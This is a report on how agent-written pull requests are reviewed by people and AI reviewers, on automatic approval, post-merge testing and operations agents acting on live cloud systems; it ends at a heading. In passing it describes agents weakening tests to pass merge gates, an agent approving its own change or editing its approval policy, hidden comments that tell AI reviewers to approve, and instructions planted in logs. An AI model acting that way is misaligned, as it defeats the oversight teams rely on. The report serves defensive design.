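Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report much more human review in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They chose a sample of projects from a different collection, *Agents in the Wild*, and downloaded each project's full history. In the average project, 34.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human review, compared with 30.5% of merged human ones.

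| | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 2,807 with more than 100 stars | 2,860 with at least 10 stars and both agent and human pull requests |
| Dates of agents' work | Up to August 1, 2025 | Mostly May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Pull requests counted | All, including rejected ones | Merged ones only |
| Evidence of human review | A comment by a person | A person taking part in the review thread |
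| Averaging | Each pull request counts equally | Each project counts equally |
| Agent pull requests without human review | 84% | 34.5% |

The 84% includes pull requests with no review or only agent reviews, so it is the closest match to Agarwal and colleagues' figure. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap.

**The choice of projects.** In the repositories where Duma and colleagues also had human pull requests to compare, 70% of agent pull requests and 69% of human ones had no comment from a person. In the other repositories, 90% of agent pull requests had none. Agarwal and colleagues only sampled projects with both kinds of pull request, so their projects are probably more like the first group. The similar rates for agents and humans also suggest that people in the first group of projects weren't ignoring agents' work in particular.

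Agarwal and colleagues counted every merged pull request equally and found that more than half of those by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for pull requests by humans, which stayed near 14%. The AIDev data ends before most of this decline.

**What counts as a review.** Duma and colleagues count a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. They may also have missed some written reviews, because they analyzed 39,122 comments, which is the number of general discussion comments in the AIDev dataset. According to Li and colleagues, AIDev stores another 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code separately. If Duma and colleagues left these out, a pull request could count as unreviewed even if a reviewer commented on ten lines before approving it. They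 also included rejected pull requests, which people often close without comment.

Giving each project equal weight, whatever its size, probably explains most of the difference between the two human figures from Agarwal and colleagues, 30.5% for the average project and about 14% for all pull requests together. Suppose a large project merges 1,000 agent pull requests and leaves 100 unreviewed, while a small one merges ten and leaves six unreviewed. The average of the two projects' rates, 10% and 60%, is 35%, but only 106 of the 1,010 pull requests, about 10%, had no review.

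Agarwal and colleagues' later figures better reflect current practice in public projects. In 2025, many projects merged agents' work without any visible human review. By early 2026, people took part in reviewing about seven in eight merged agent pull requests. The unreviewed ones come from a minority of projects, since the median project's share of unreviewed merges was close to zero in every month.

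Among projects that merge some work without review, agents' tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams save their attention for riskier changes. That is reasonable in general, but skipping review of tests is risky when a merge gate depends on them. If an agent weakens the web shop's invoice test and nobody notices, the next faulty invoice change can pass.

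### When the only reviewer is the person who started the agent

The person who reviews an agent's pull request may be the same developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues counted that developer as the author and sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review.

| People in the review thread | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
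| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

On this count, a second person took part in about 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the person who submitted the pull request also merged it in 78% of merged agent cases, compared with 58% of human ones. Someone else may still have approved some of these changes before the merge.

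Agent pull requests get more independent human review than human ones if the agent counts as the author, but less if the developer who started it does. In the first case, the developer is a separate reviewer, and about 66% of agent pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48% of human pull requests. In the second case, the agent is only a tool and the developer is checking her own work, so the figure for agents drops to 25%.

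A developer who reviews her own agent's change didn't write the code, so she may notice mistakes that she would overlook in her own. But she decided what the agent should do, and she probably wants the task finished. Suppose she tells the agent that each order should have exactly one delivery charge, forgetting that the shop charges separately for furniture. The agent follows her instruction, and when she reviews the change, she looks for one charge, finds it and approves. A colleague who handles furniture orders would be much more likely to object.

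Her review is therefore useful for catching the agent's mistakes but offers weak protection against her own. GitHub applies a stricter rule to Copilot's pull requests and doesn't count the requester's approval. One careful reader may be enough for routine work with a clear test, even if she started the agent. A second person's review is worth the extra time when the change affects how the shop charges customers.

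In a scheduled run, the developer who wrote the instruction didn't choose the bug, so she has less of a stake in the fix but may also know less about it.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Comments give some idea of how thoroughly people review. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, half of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. By early 2026, the agents' pull requests merged in a median of two to three hours, compared with about eight for human ones. Some of these differences could be because the agents' tasks were simpler.

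*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviews of agents' work may therefore be less thorough on average, while the difficult cases take longer.

Some comments aren't really judgments about the code. Duma and colleagues classed 28% of people's comments on agent pull requests as instructions to an agent, such as asking it to fix a failing check. Their "human review" category includes both detailed criticism and remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Manji found that an engineer's comment at Bashi AI could be a review that an agent had drafted.

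Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied whether individual reviewers change how they review as they see more agent code. They selected 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of all reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

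Reviewers may have started approving out of habit, like the testers in Anthropic's study who refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Yu and colleagues favor this explanation. They found that approval rates for human pull requests fell in the same repositories, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more generous to everyone, and that the typical agent pull request hadn't become smaller.

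But the agents may have improved, and even a careful reviewer writes fewer comments when there are fewer mistakes to point out. The drop in comments is therefore weak evidence of less inspection. Yu and colleagues treat it as a sign of less inspection because they argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the code would approve more often but inspect it just as closely. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and without one they can't tell whether reviewers approved out of habit or justified trust.

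The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This may only mean that pull requests waited longer in a queue, since nobody recorded how long the reviewer spent reading.

This result and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that review became more common can both be true, though Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between them. A project can start reviewing pull requests that it used to merge unread while its experienced reviewers write less about each one. The studies' periods also differ, since the reviews Yu and colleagues studied end around when the unreviewed share in Agarwal and colleagues' data began to fall.

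Asking reviewers what they understood would be a more direct test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of finished work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause releases that depend on the work until they could.

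An auditor would need to check only a random sample of changes. If people failed to understand a quarter of the changes, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand only one in 20, the auditor would need 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues haven't shown that the audits work in practice, but a small team could try the basic idea by asking a reviewer to explain a few recent merges.

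### A company that doubled its pull requests

Public projects offer limited evidence of how people review code at a company where reviewing is part of the job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

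The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes in the same month, is an increase of 1.46 times. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the records don't show how many sessions were unattended.

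Because the number of active developers also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
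| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total also tripled, the number of pull requests without human review grew roughly ninefold. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, 11 had no human review. It later had 310 for every earlier 100, and 32% of those, or about 99, had no human review.

As review work increased, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers at this company seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have given each change the same attention.

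The available measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. For example, if the web shop's agent drops the tax from the delivery charge, the team might not notice until the accountant does, and would then probably correct the line in a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. The company may also have skipped human review mainly on safer changes, or the automated reviewers may have caught some of the mistakes.

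The company is also an unusually favorable case. It gave developers unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and the gains were concentrated in newer repositories. A team with old, fragile code might get fewer extra pull requests and need more time to review each one.

### How much review a team has time for

Agents can open more pull requests than a team has time to review properly. Suppose a team of ten engineers receives 60 agent pull requests a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The reviews need 60 × 20 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. If each engineer can spend an hour and a half a day on them, the team has only 15 hours.

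The team could split its time evenly, at 15 minutes per pull request, or review 45 properly and merge the other 15 unread. If it did neither, the queue would grow by 15 pull requests a day, or 75 in a working week.

These figures are for one reviewer per pull request. If the team wants two people to read each one, it needs 40 hours. Reviewers also spend time on pull requests that are then rejected. At the 63% merge rate that Peralta and colleagues found, the team would merge about 38 of the 60 pull requests and spend roughly 32 minutes of review for each one it merged. If the agents' output doubled while the engineers' time stayed the same, each pull request would get seven and a half minutes of review.

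Sorting by risk can help. If 20 of the 60 changes are simple enough to check in five minutes each, they take 100 minutes. The other 40 take 800 minutes at 20 minutes each, so the total is exactly the 15 hours available. But someone has to decide which changes are simple before reading them. A two-line change to the invoice code looks easier than a 200-line update to the help pages, but it can do far more harm.

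The team could also start fewer agent runs. At 20 minutes per review, it can review 45 pull requests a day, and nobody has time to properly check any more than that. This limit is easy to miss with unattended runs, because they take almost none of the engineers' time until their pull requests arrive.

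## AI reviewers, automatic approval and testing after merge

The team that receives 60 agent pull requests a day is five hours short of review time. If it doesn't want to start fewer runs, it can let software do some of the reading, let software approve some changes, or merge changes before testing them.

Anthropic does all of these. Clinton, its deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Few companies face an increase that large. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* cites a study of roughly 400 companies in which AI use rose by 65% but the number of pull requests rose by only about 8%.

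### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is an agent that comments on pull requests and, in some setups, approves them. Anthropic released a preview of one, Code Review, on March 9, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic rolls out Code Reviews that can catch bugs*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes its steps.

When someone opens a pull request, Code Review starts several agents that look for bugs in parallel. On the invoice fix, one agent might follow the delivery charge through the tax calculation while another checks what happens to old orders. Code Review uses more agents for large changes and gives trivial ones a quick pass.

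The agents then check their findings to remove false alarms. Clinton says Anthropic requires them to write a proof that each finding is valid. For example, an agent that suspects a missing tax could construct an order that produces the wrong total. The software then ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts one overview comment and comments on specific lines.

An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. For 60 pull requests a day, that would be $900 to $1,500.

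The verification step matters because developers stop reading comments that are usually wrong. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early attempt that gave each change to one model with a simple prompt. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialized reviewers for areas such as security and performance. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system also approves clean code and blocks merges that have serious problems.

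### What Anthropic reports about its own reviewer

Anthropic says 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments before it used Code Review, and 54% do now. The tool finds issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. It once flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards they would not have noticed the problem.

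These are Anthropic's figures for a product it sells, and they count comments rather than bugs prevented. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but an engineer in a hurry may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

None of this shows how many bugs the reviewer misses. The closest figure comes from Clinton, who estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most.

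### AI reviewers in public projects

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,109 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Its main comparison uses the 2,456 that reviewers commented on without giving a formal verdict.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers only | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
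| Both, mostly AI | 117 | 63.25% | 14.53% | 22.22% |
| Both equally | 604 | 61.09% | 21.19% | 17.72% |
| Both, mostly people | 278 | 67.99% | 14.75% | 17.27% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. That may be good advice, but the gap of 23 percentage points is weak evidence for it, because people tend to comment on changes they might want, while an automatic reviewer comments on every change it receives.

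An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests that its maintainers want and 100 that they don't care about. They merge 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. People comment on 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the AI reviewer alone comments on the rest. The project then merges 64 + 6 = 70 of the 100 that people commented on, and 16 + 24 = 40 of the 100 that only the AI reviewer commented on. The gap is 30 percentage points, even though no comment changed any decision.

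The table fits this explanation fairly well. The merge rate is at least 61% wherever a person took part, even when AI reviewers outnumbered people. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

The researchers identified reviewers from comments on the code, so the "AI only" group may also include pull requests that a person approved without commenting. Some of the reviewers they counted look like security scanners, including one that had commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests in this group.

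The researchers blame noisy comments for part of the gap. In 60.2% of those 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. But they didn't measure the 127 merged ones in the same way, so we can't tell whether noise was worse in the pull requests that failed. They also cite earlier research in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. Anthropic's low error rate is consistent with this, because a comment can be correct and still not worth acting on.

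In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (November 2026), Xu, Medappa and Tunc studied whether an AI reviewer reduces project maintainers' work. They followed 689 maintainers who started using Copilot's reviewer and 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026, and compared how the two groups changed.

After adopting the reviewer, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributors sent many more pull requests in the first month, but the number from people later fell below the comparison group's, while the number from automated accounts kept rising. The reviewer seems to have brought in more work as well as helping with it, although maintainers may have adopted it because they expected to be busier.

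Xu and colleagues also compared pull requests that had a Copilot review with all those that didn't, whoever wrote them. At any given moment, human pull requests with a review merged at a 4.2% higher rate, and those from automated accounts merged at a 21.5% lower rate. Because the comparison group included human pull requests, the lower rate may partly reflect slower handling of automated pull requests in general. Most of the automated accounts follow fixed rules, for example to update packages, and accounts run by AI agents opened only 1.7% of all pull requests.

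### When software can approve

In March 2026, Anthropic described approval as a decision for people. By November, both GitHub and Anthropic offered approvals by software.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count towards a merge gate. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that does count. The option is off by default. Administrators of an enterprise, an organization or a single repository can control it, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The web shop could let Copilot approve changes to the help pages and have people approve changes to the invoice code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they cancel a person's under the same rule.

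It is unclear whether Copilot can give such an approval to a pull request that its own cloud agent wrote. GitHub has expanded the reviewer to fully review the cloud agent's pull requests, but its announcements of that change and of the approvals don't cover whether Copilot can approve them. If it can, Copilot could write a change, review it and satisfy the merge gate in a repository that requires one approval. A team that doesn't want this can require approval from a code owner and list only people as owners.

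Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Approvals, is part of Claude Ship, which also includes Code Review and an agent called PR Steward. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes how they divide the work. PR Steward repairs failing tests and responds to reviewers' comments, but can't approve or merge. Claude Approvals follows a policy file that the team writes and keeps in the repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others. An agent could also propose a change to the policy file, so the team should require a person to approve any edit to it.

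Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode, so they can see what Claude would have approved before its approvals count. The Claude Code team introduced automatic review gradually, over more than six months. Wu told Willison that people reviewed everything at first, and that the team stopped requiring human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching every issue in them. Code owners still read all changes to the core of the product. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases for future versions of the reviewer.

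Clinton describes similar precautions across the company. A new AI reviewer's comments first go to a person for approval, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. People also check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward risky changes.

Checking a sample of approvals works much better for estimating their overall quality than for catching individual mistakes. Suppose the web shop's software approves 300 changes a month, six of them bad, and a developer checks 30 at random. Even if she recognizes every bad change she sees, she has only about a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six. Sampling riskier changes more often improves her chances if the team has judged the risks correctly.

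Companies that use automatic approval report good results. Intercom, which makes customer service software, approved 19.2% of its pull requests automatically as of April 2026, according to Honeycomb. Intercom reverts 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the software that runs on its servers, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Honeycomb notes that people may now be handling the harder changes, which would raise their revert rate even if their work were as good as before.

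On Anthropic's Claude Code team, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team may therefore still have had about as many bad changes to deal with, even though each change was apparently safer.

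### Whether people still need to review

Monperrus (2026) goes further than any of these companies, arguing in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. He says agents can now serve all four purposes he lists for review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. His paper presents no new experiment.

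He also argues that having people review code written by agents doesn't work. The code looks right, the tests pass and a careful reading would take too long, so the reviewer approves the code without reading it carefully. As agents write more, the queue grows and the reviews get worse. He proposes having an independent agent review the code and call a person when the agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. People would still have to approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

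The record supports much of Monperrus's criticism of human review, which became rarer at the company that doubled its pull requests per engineer. But poor human review doesn't prove that agents review well. He relies heavily on a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in public projects. An agent in that test is told about the bug, while a reviewer has to notice one that nobody has reported.

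The most important objection is that the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it may overlook the same bugs. Suppose one reviewing agent misses 20% of serious bugs. If a second independently misses 20%, only 4% will get past both. If the second misses the same bugs as the first, 20% will still get past both, and the team will have paid for a second review that found nothing new.

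Monperrus acknowledges this problem and suggests requiring several different models to agree. Clinton says Anthropic's reviewers don't share blind spots because each has its own narrow task. Neither reports how often a writing model and a reviewing model miss the same bug. A team could start to measure this by collecting bugs that its coding agent wrote and people later found, then checking how many each reviewer misses and how many they all miss.

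Using different models wouldn't help if the instructions were wrong. For example, if the developer forgot to include the separate delivery charge for furniture, any reviewing agent that relies on the same instructions may accept a result that omits it.

Agents that review code are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone can hide a comment in the code that tells the agent to approve the change, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem. The problem matters more when an agent's approval counts towards the merge gate. Using several reviewing agents provides less protection than their number suggests, because they all read the same planted text.

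Another objection concerns accountability, because many legal and company rules were written for decisions made by a named person. Monperrus would keep people in charge of regulated code and treat agent approval elsewhere like any other automated check. Anthropic logs each automatic approval along with the signals and reasoning behind it. This record is more accurate than one in which agents approve through a person's account, but the company still has to decide who is accountable for a mistake. The person who wrote the approval policy is an obvious candidate, although they may never have seen the change.

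People also learn how the software works by reviewing code. If nobody at the web shop has read the invoice code for a year, a failure at night will take longer to understand. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations on request, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that would be lost without human review.

Anthropic's own experience partly supports both sides. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the company's October 2026 post, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, in which seven engineers describe building a new system to store the company's code. All seven rate Claude as a better coder than themselves, but they still review every change to the system, examining the change's purpose instead of reading every line. Very often, their job was to tell Claude "no", for example when it broke a basic rule of the design. Monperrus thinks such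 questions belong in separate design reviews, but the engineers on this project found that Claude could break those rules while writing the code, after the design was settled.

### Merge queues and tests after the merge

When review gets faster, testing becomes the bottleneck. Many busy teams use a merge queue, which checks each change against the latest version of the branch (Atlassian, *Merge queues open beta*). If the invoice fix fails once a colleague's tax change is included, the queue removes the fix but leaves its pull request open, and the other changes can continue (Atlassian, *Merge queues*). A queue can also test several changes together to save time, as GitHub does when merging its own code (GitHub, 2024).

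Anthropic has exceeded the limits of merge queues. According to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, or about one every three seconds. If tests took ten minutes and a queue tested one group at a time, each group would need about 208 changes. If 1% of changes failed independently, only about 12% of the groups would pass. A queue can test several groups at once, but a failure in one can force it to retest the later ones.

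Anthropic reports a related problem with merge queues, which lock the whole repository while they merge and so don't work when thousands of changes arrive in parallel. The company therefore concentrates on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment, according to a Japanese-language article by the technology site @IT. Claude quickly repairs the resulting conflicts.

When tests run after the merge, the main branch may contain faulty code for a while, and other agents may start work from it. The team also has to delay deployment until the tests pass. If the web shop moved its tests to after the merge but kept GitHub's sample job, which deploys whenever code reaches the main branch, customers could get the new invoices before the tests had finished.

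Base Power, an energy company, chose the opposite approach. Its *Merge, Don’t Queue* says nobody there thoroughly reviews 200 pull requests a week, so the company uses AI reviewers and tests each change heavily before the merge. Those tests include whole-system tests that teams usually run at night or before a release. Anthropic merges about a thousand times as many changes, so Base Power's approach is probably closer to what most teams can use.

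### Gradual release and rollback

A team can also use gradual release and automatic rollback to limit the damage from mistakes that pass every test, and neither needs a person to be present. In a gradual release, a small share of customers gets the new version first, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Automatic rollback returns customers to the old version when a measurement, such as the number of errors, crosses a limit.

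Suppose the web shop handles 100 orders an hour and uses the new invoice code for 5% of customers. If the code is faulty and the software rolls it back after two hours, about ten customers will have received a wrong invoice, compared with about 200 in a full release.

The rollback works only if the software measures something that the fault changes. A crash in the new code raises the error count, but leaving out the tax doesn't, because the page still works, so the release would continue to everyone. Rolling back also doesn't recall invoices that customers have already received.

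### Incidents at Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which makes system-monitoring software, uses feature flags to turn new code on or off without another deployment. It also separates its systems so that a failure in one is less likely to spread. The company reports no catastrophic failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database.

It does have many more incidents. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026.

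| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| January to March 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| April to June 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Honeycomb estimates that its pull request output rose to about 2.5 times the earlier level. Incidents over the two quarters averaged 2.3 times the 2024 figure, so each change was about as likely to cause an incident as before. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Honeycomb also reorganized its work during that time. The company believes it can't isolate AI as a cause because AI is too deeply involved in its work.

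Automatic approval can't explain the increase, because Honeycomb doesn't use it. Unattended runs can't explain much of it either. The company's own unattended agent, which a developer starts from an issue or a comment, produced only 8.4% of merges in June and fewer in earlier months.

A team that merges two and a half times as many changes should therefore probably expect two to three times as many incidents, even if the quality of each change stays the same. Honeycomb says the extra incidents have strained the teams that handle them, and it is adding automated checks to try to reduce them.

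## Operations agents that act on running systems

An operations agent investigates or changes running systems, so its mistakes can affect customers immediately, whereas a coding agent's mistakes usually have to get through a pull request first. If the web shop's invoice service slows down at night, the operations agent might restart it, change a setting or delete old files, and each command runs directly on the live server.

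Engineers call this work site reliability engineering (SRE). Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell agents for it. These agents could help a company like Honeycomb, which has almost three times as many incidents as before.

### One incident from alert to repair

Microsoft describes how its Azure SRE Agent handles an alert at 3:47am:

1. The alert arrives. PagerDuty reports high memory use on an application called prod-api, and the agent acknowledges the alert. People decided earlier which alerts the agent would handle and what it could change.

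2. The agent diagnoses the fault. Memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, nobody has deployed new code recently, and the agent's notes record that a restart fixed a similar problem in January.

3. The agent proposes a restart and gives its evidence, with buttons to approve or deny it. If the team has chosen Review mode, an administrator decides here. In Autonomous mode, the agent goes ahead without asking.

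4. The agent restarts the application. In a similar example, Microsoft's *Run modes* warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

5. The agent checks the result. Memory use has fallen to 42%, so it marks the incident as resolved. A person can review all this in the morning, but can't prevent any of it by then.

In Review mode, an administrator has to be awake to approve the agent's action, although Microsoft presents this as something the agent does "while you sleep". Acknowledging a PagerDuty alert normally stops it from passing to the next engineer on call, so the team should make sure the agent's request also wakes someone.

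The final check shows only that memory use fell. If a bug is slowly filling the memory, the alert will come back. Fixing the bug takes a code change, which can go through the usual pull request.

### Approval settings in AWS and Azure

Until August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate faults but not repair them. In June, AWS said the agent's tools could not change a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases. On August 25, AWS introduced "directed actions", which are operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform (AWS, *What's new*, 2026). Actions that create or modify resources are off by default.

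To turn them on, a team gives the agent a role, a set of permissions in the team's AWS account. AWS's ready-made *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) covers nearly every service except those that manage identities and accounts. But the role only sets an upper limit. A person has to approve every change, and the agent then gets temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature on two staged faults. In one, he removed a firewall rule so that an application couldn't reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because AWS's list of supported actions didn't include restoring such a rule. In the other, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, Takayama approved it, and the application recovered. Two tests are too few to show how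 often the agent's repairs succeed.

Azure SRE Agent can also make changes without approval. In 2025, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* still listed Review as the default for incident response plans, which match alerts to agents. By June, Microsoft had made Autonomous the default for these plans.

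A new Azure SRE Agent has read-only access by default, according to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*. If an Autonomous plan calls for a restart the agent lacks permission to perform, the agent asks an administrator to authorize it with their own permissions (Microsoft, *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*). Both products therefore restrict their agents at first. Once a team grants write access, AWS's agent still asks about each change, while Azure's agent acts without asking under a new plan unless the team picks Review.

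| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only investigation | On by default | On by default for the resources a team selects |
| Changes that wait for approval | Off by default | Review mode |
| Changes without approval | None to AWS resources | Autonomous mode, the default for new incident plans |
| Permissions for a change | Temporary and limited to the approved operation | Whatever the team has granted the agent |
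| Deleting resources | Refused even with approval | Blocked |

Microsoft gives conflicting advice about which mode to use. *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents, but Microsoft's *Incident response plans* recommends Autonomous for the most severe outages and Review for lesser alerts. Waiting does more harm during a severe outage, but severe outages also tend to involve the systems where a wrong repair would do the most damage. Google seems to give more weight to the risk of a wrong repair. According to Augment Code, a company that sells AI coding tools, Google's AI Operator needs an engineer's review for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents.

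### Which actions can be undone

Whether an action needs approval depends partly on how easily the team can reverse it. Even a reversible action may have effects before the team reverses it.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Add servers | Remove them | The extra cost |
| Turn off a feature | Turn it on again | Sales lost in between |
| Restart a service | Nothing to reverse | Interrupted orders and lost evidence about the fault |
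| Change a setting | Restore the old value, if someone recorded it | Mistakes made under the new setting |
| Open a firewall | Close it | Any data that left |
| Delete a server | Rebuild it | Hours of downtime |
| Delete a database | Restore a backup | Orders missing since the backup |
| Email customers | Impossible | The email |

In Azure's Review mode, the approval buttons cover only infrastructure operations. The agent must wait for permission to restart a service, but can send an email without asking unless the team adds a separate control. A mistaken restart is much easier to recover from than a mistaken email.

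Microsoft says its Azure agent never runs delete or remove commands, or any command for Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. But other commands can also be destructive. For example, shortening how long a database keeps its backups can erase the older ones.

### Substitutes for approval

Microsoft argues that human review suits irreversible, high-consequence actions, but that someone who has to approve everything is still operating the system "one click at a time". It also advises designing systems on the assumption that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, perhaps because of an instruction planted in a log. In June, AWS listed its agent's inability to change resources as a safeguard against planted instructions. Teams that now allow changes must rely on approval and other limits instead.

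**Runbooks approved in advance.** A runbook is a written procedure for a known problem. The web shop could let its agent restart the invoice service once if memory use passes 90% and nobody has deployed new code that day. Microsoft suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching the cases that people consistently approve to Autonomous. However, two faults can have the same symptoms, so the agent may apply an approved procedure to the wrong one.

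A team can also write rules about tools, but the effect of some rules depends on the mode. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, Azure treats an "ask" rule as approved in Autonomous mode. If the web shop writes "ask before deployments" and then selects Autonomous, the agent can deploy without asking anyone. A "deny" rule still blocks the action unless an administrator has written a separate check that overrides it.

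**Limits on scope.** Microsoft recommends giving an agent access to a single resource at first, and to a whole subscription only for development and testing. If the web shop has ten identical servers and lets the agent restart one at a time, a needless restart leaves nine running. But limiting the number of systems doesn't account for their importance. If all ten servers use the same database, one wrong change to it can stop the whole shop.

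Some tools offer a dry run, which shows what a command would change without changing anything. Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud systems, can list the servers and settings that a proposed change would affect. A person or an automated check can then notice if the agent has picked the wrong server. A dry run can't show whether restarting the right server will solve the problem.

**Automatic rollback.** Before changing a setting, the software can save the old value and restore it if errors haven't dropped after, say, ten minutes. As with merged code, this works only if the software measures the right thing. AWS says its repair plans include steps to check the result and reverse the change if necessary. Using a separate program to check is safer, because an agent that misread the fault may also misread the result.

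**Changes through pull requests.** Many teams keep their server settings in a repository and apply them from there. The agent can propose a new memory limit as a pull request, with the same tests and merge gate as any other change. Microsoft's agent can also open a work item or start a GitHub Actions workflow instead of acting directly. A pull request is slower than a direct change, but it keeps the repository accurate. If the agent raises the limit only on the live server, the next deployment may restore the old value and cause the fault again.

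### How often agents repair faults

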